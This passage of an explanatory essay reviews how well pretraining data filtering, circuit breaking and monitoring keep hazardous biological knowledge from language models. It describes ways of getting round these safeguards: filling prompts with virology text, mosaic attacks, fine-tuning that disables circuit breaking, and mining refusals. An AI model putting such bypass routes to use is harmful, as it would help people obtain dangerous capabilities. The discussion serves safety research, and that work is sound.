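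The argument is conceptual, with no experiments to support it, and it applies better to some kinds of knowledge than others. The user in the example already knows what a tiger is. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge usually lacks it, and so can describe the goal but not the missing steps. The argument also assumes that the model can infer the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Some facts cannot be inferred this way, such as the years of historical events that Deeb and Roger used to test unlearning. The same is true of many laboratory results, which nobody could have predicted with confidence. Removing such facts should give more lasting protection than removing a name or a conclusion that a model can easily reconstruct.

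### Deriving what is missing

In 2025, the reader who wrote about shadows thought language models might never be able to reconstruct missing knowledge, because this resembles innovation and models had been poor at it. In 2026, AI agents solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. These results make the reader's view hard to maintain, at least for subjects where reasoning and calculation are enough.

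Physics offers a more controlled test. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. Many are variations on published calculations. One starts from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding result in four dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them numerically and avoid errors where the equations break down. These are the numbers of problems that each agent solved:

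| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted the problems only once in each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Removing web search made little difference overall, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

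The best models can extend a known method to a new case almost without error. A developer who removed only particular results, and left the methods that produce them, would therefore gain little protection in a subject like theoretical physics. But none of the tested models had lost the methods, so the test doesn't show whether a model could rebuild those too. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problems to a strong model trained without the relevant papers.

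The weaker models' mistakes suggest that rebuilding a method is considerably harder than applying one. With web search, Gemini and GLM copied formulas from the five-dimensional paper into the four-dimensional problem without adapting them. Without search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths when the problem called for areas. *PHYRD* (2026) is a benchmark that includes 43 problems in which models must work out a theory under changed conditions. It found that tools greatly reduced calculation errors but had little effect on conceptual errors. A model that lacks a concept may therefore gain more from a document that explains it than from a calculator or programming tool.

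Reasoning is also limited in subjects such as biology because, unlike a mathematical proof, a biological procedure has to be tried before the model can be sure it works. Chandra and colleagues also think that human experts still have to set the direction of physics research, because in their experience agents are poor at choosing worthwhile problems and at changing course when one proves too hard. If that also holds in other sciences, a beginner would have trouble using a filtered model to rebuild a whole field. These limits apply to current models, however, and Roland and colleagues found that larger models were better in absolute terms at subjects missing from their training.

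### Models that keep learning

A reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and derive whatever they lack. Roland and colleagues reply that both GRAM and data filtering would still help. They consider a user who fills the prompt with virology text so that the model can derive dangerous instructions from it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor the prompt and step in before the model answers. Deriving the knowledge also takes more computation than already having it, because the model must first process perhaps millions of tokens of virology.

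Today, a user who relies on the prompt has to supply the missing material again in each new conversation. This burden would shrink if models learned continually. A model that kept what it learned would need to read the material only once, and the user would then have something close to the unfiltered model.

Monitoring works best when the material is easy to recognise, such as a large collection of virology papers. It is less reliable against mosaic attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. If a model derives the knowledge from what it has already learned, the prompt may contain nothing suspicious, and the developer has to check the model's reasoning and answers instead. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a malicious user may also learn from a refusal which information is worth pursuing.

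For open-weight models, only the point about cost still applies, because nobody monitors the prompts and users can connect any search tool, supply any document and let the model reason for as long as they can afford. A developer therefore has to estimate before release what users could achieve with all of these. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight model whose pretraining data the company said it had filtered, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing available, and also trained it on hacking exercises.

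The resulting models performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public. This test is much more realistic than an open-book exam because it combines fine-tuning with search. But it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed, which would require a comparison with an unfiltered version of the same model. The test is also limited to a 2025 model. The open-weight models in the physics test solved about half of the problems, so they can already do a good deal of research-level calculation. If later search tools or agent software make open-weight models more dangerous, developers can't recall the published weights.

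### Combining safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, partly makes up for the weaknesses of filtering. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed the open-book test even though the answers were in their context. The combination also resisted two other attacks better than filtering alone did. One attack added 16 solved questions to the prompt as examples, and the other altered the model's activations to draw out correct answers.

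No combination tested withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test, probably because the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model and put an abstract in its context.

Other researchers have tried to make the fine-tuning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also used gradient ascent throughout pretraining to suppress medical knowledge. Their one-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. In larger models, the same increase in resistance did less damage to performance on the text they wanted to keep. This should help against attackers who have little data, but we can't tell from fine-tuning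 results whether the model would also struggle to use a medical paper in its prompt.

A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its context, and this weakness of filtering can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. The developer would need only one model for all its users, and the open-book results suggest that the model could use the database well, at least for simple questions.

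Information-flow control, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe in *Position*, could help enforce this. Each document in the prompt carries a label that states who may use it. The system estimates which documents influenced an answer and applies their restrictions to it. If the labels are reliable, this can give firm guarantees that a classifier cannot, but estimating each document's influence may take more computation than generating the answer. The method also covers only information that enters through the prompt. Siddiqui and colleagues consider controls on the deployed system the best defence against dangerous answers that a model assembles from harmless knowledge in its weights, although these controls can fail too.

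The table shows which safeguards address which problem:

| Safeguard | Material in the prompt or found by search | Knowledge inferred or derived by the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | No protection | Helps by removing some of the pieces | Remains, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Circuit breaking | Worked in the open-book test | May help if the reasoning triggers it | Fine-tuning can remove it |
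| Checks on prompts and search results | Work if the material is recognisable | Little protection | Users can leave them out |
| Checks on reasoning and answers | Work if the result is recognisable | Work if the result is recognisable | Users can leave them out |
| Restricted databases and labels | Control what the system supplies | No protection | Users can substitute their own sources |

Developers of a closed model can partly cover all of these routes by combining filtering with checks on prompts, reasoning and answers. For an open-weight model, filtering and suppression during pretraining can make it harder to restore the capability by fine-tuning, but neither reliably stops a user from supplying the missing material.

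The remaining option is to restrict access to the material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that people could reverse filtering in specialised protein models at relatively low cost, and it recommends controls on access to models or data. Its authors therefore published neither the model weights nor the removed data. Restricting access can work for new or unpublished data, but it does little about papers already on the web.
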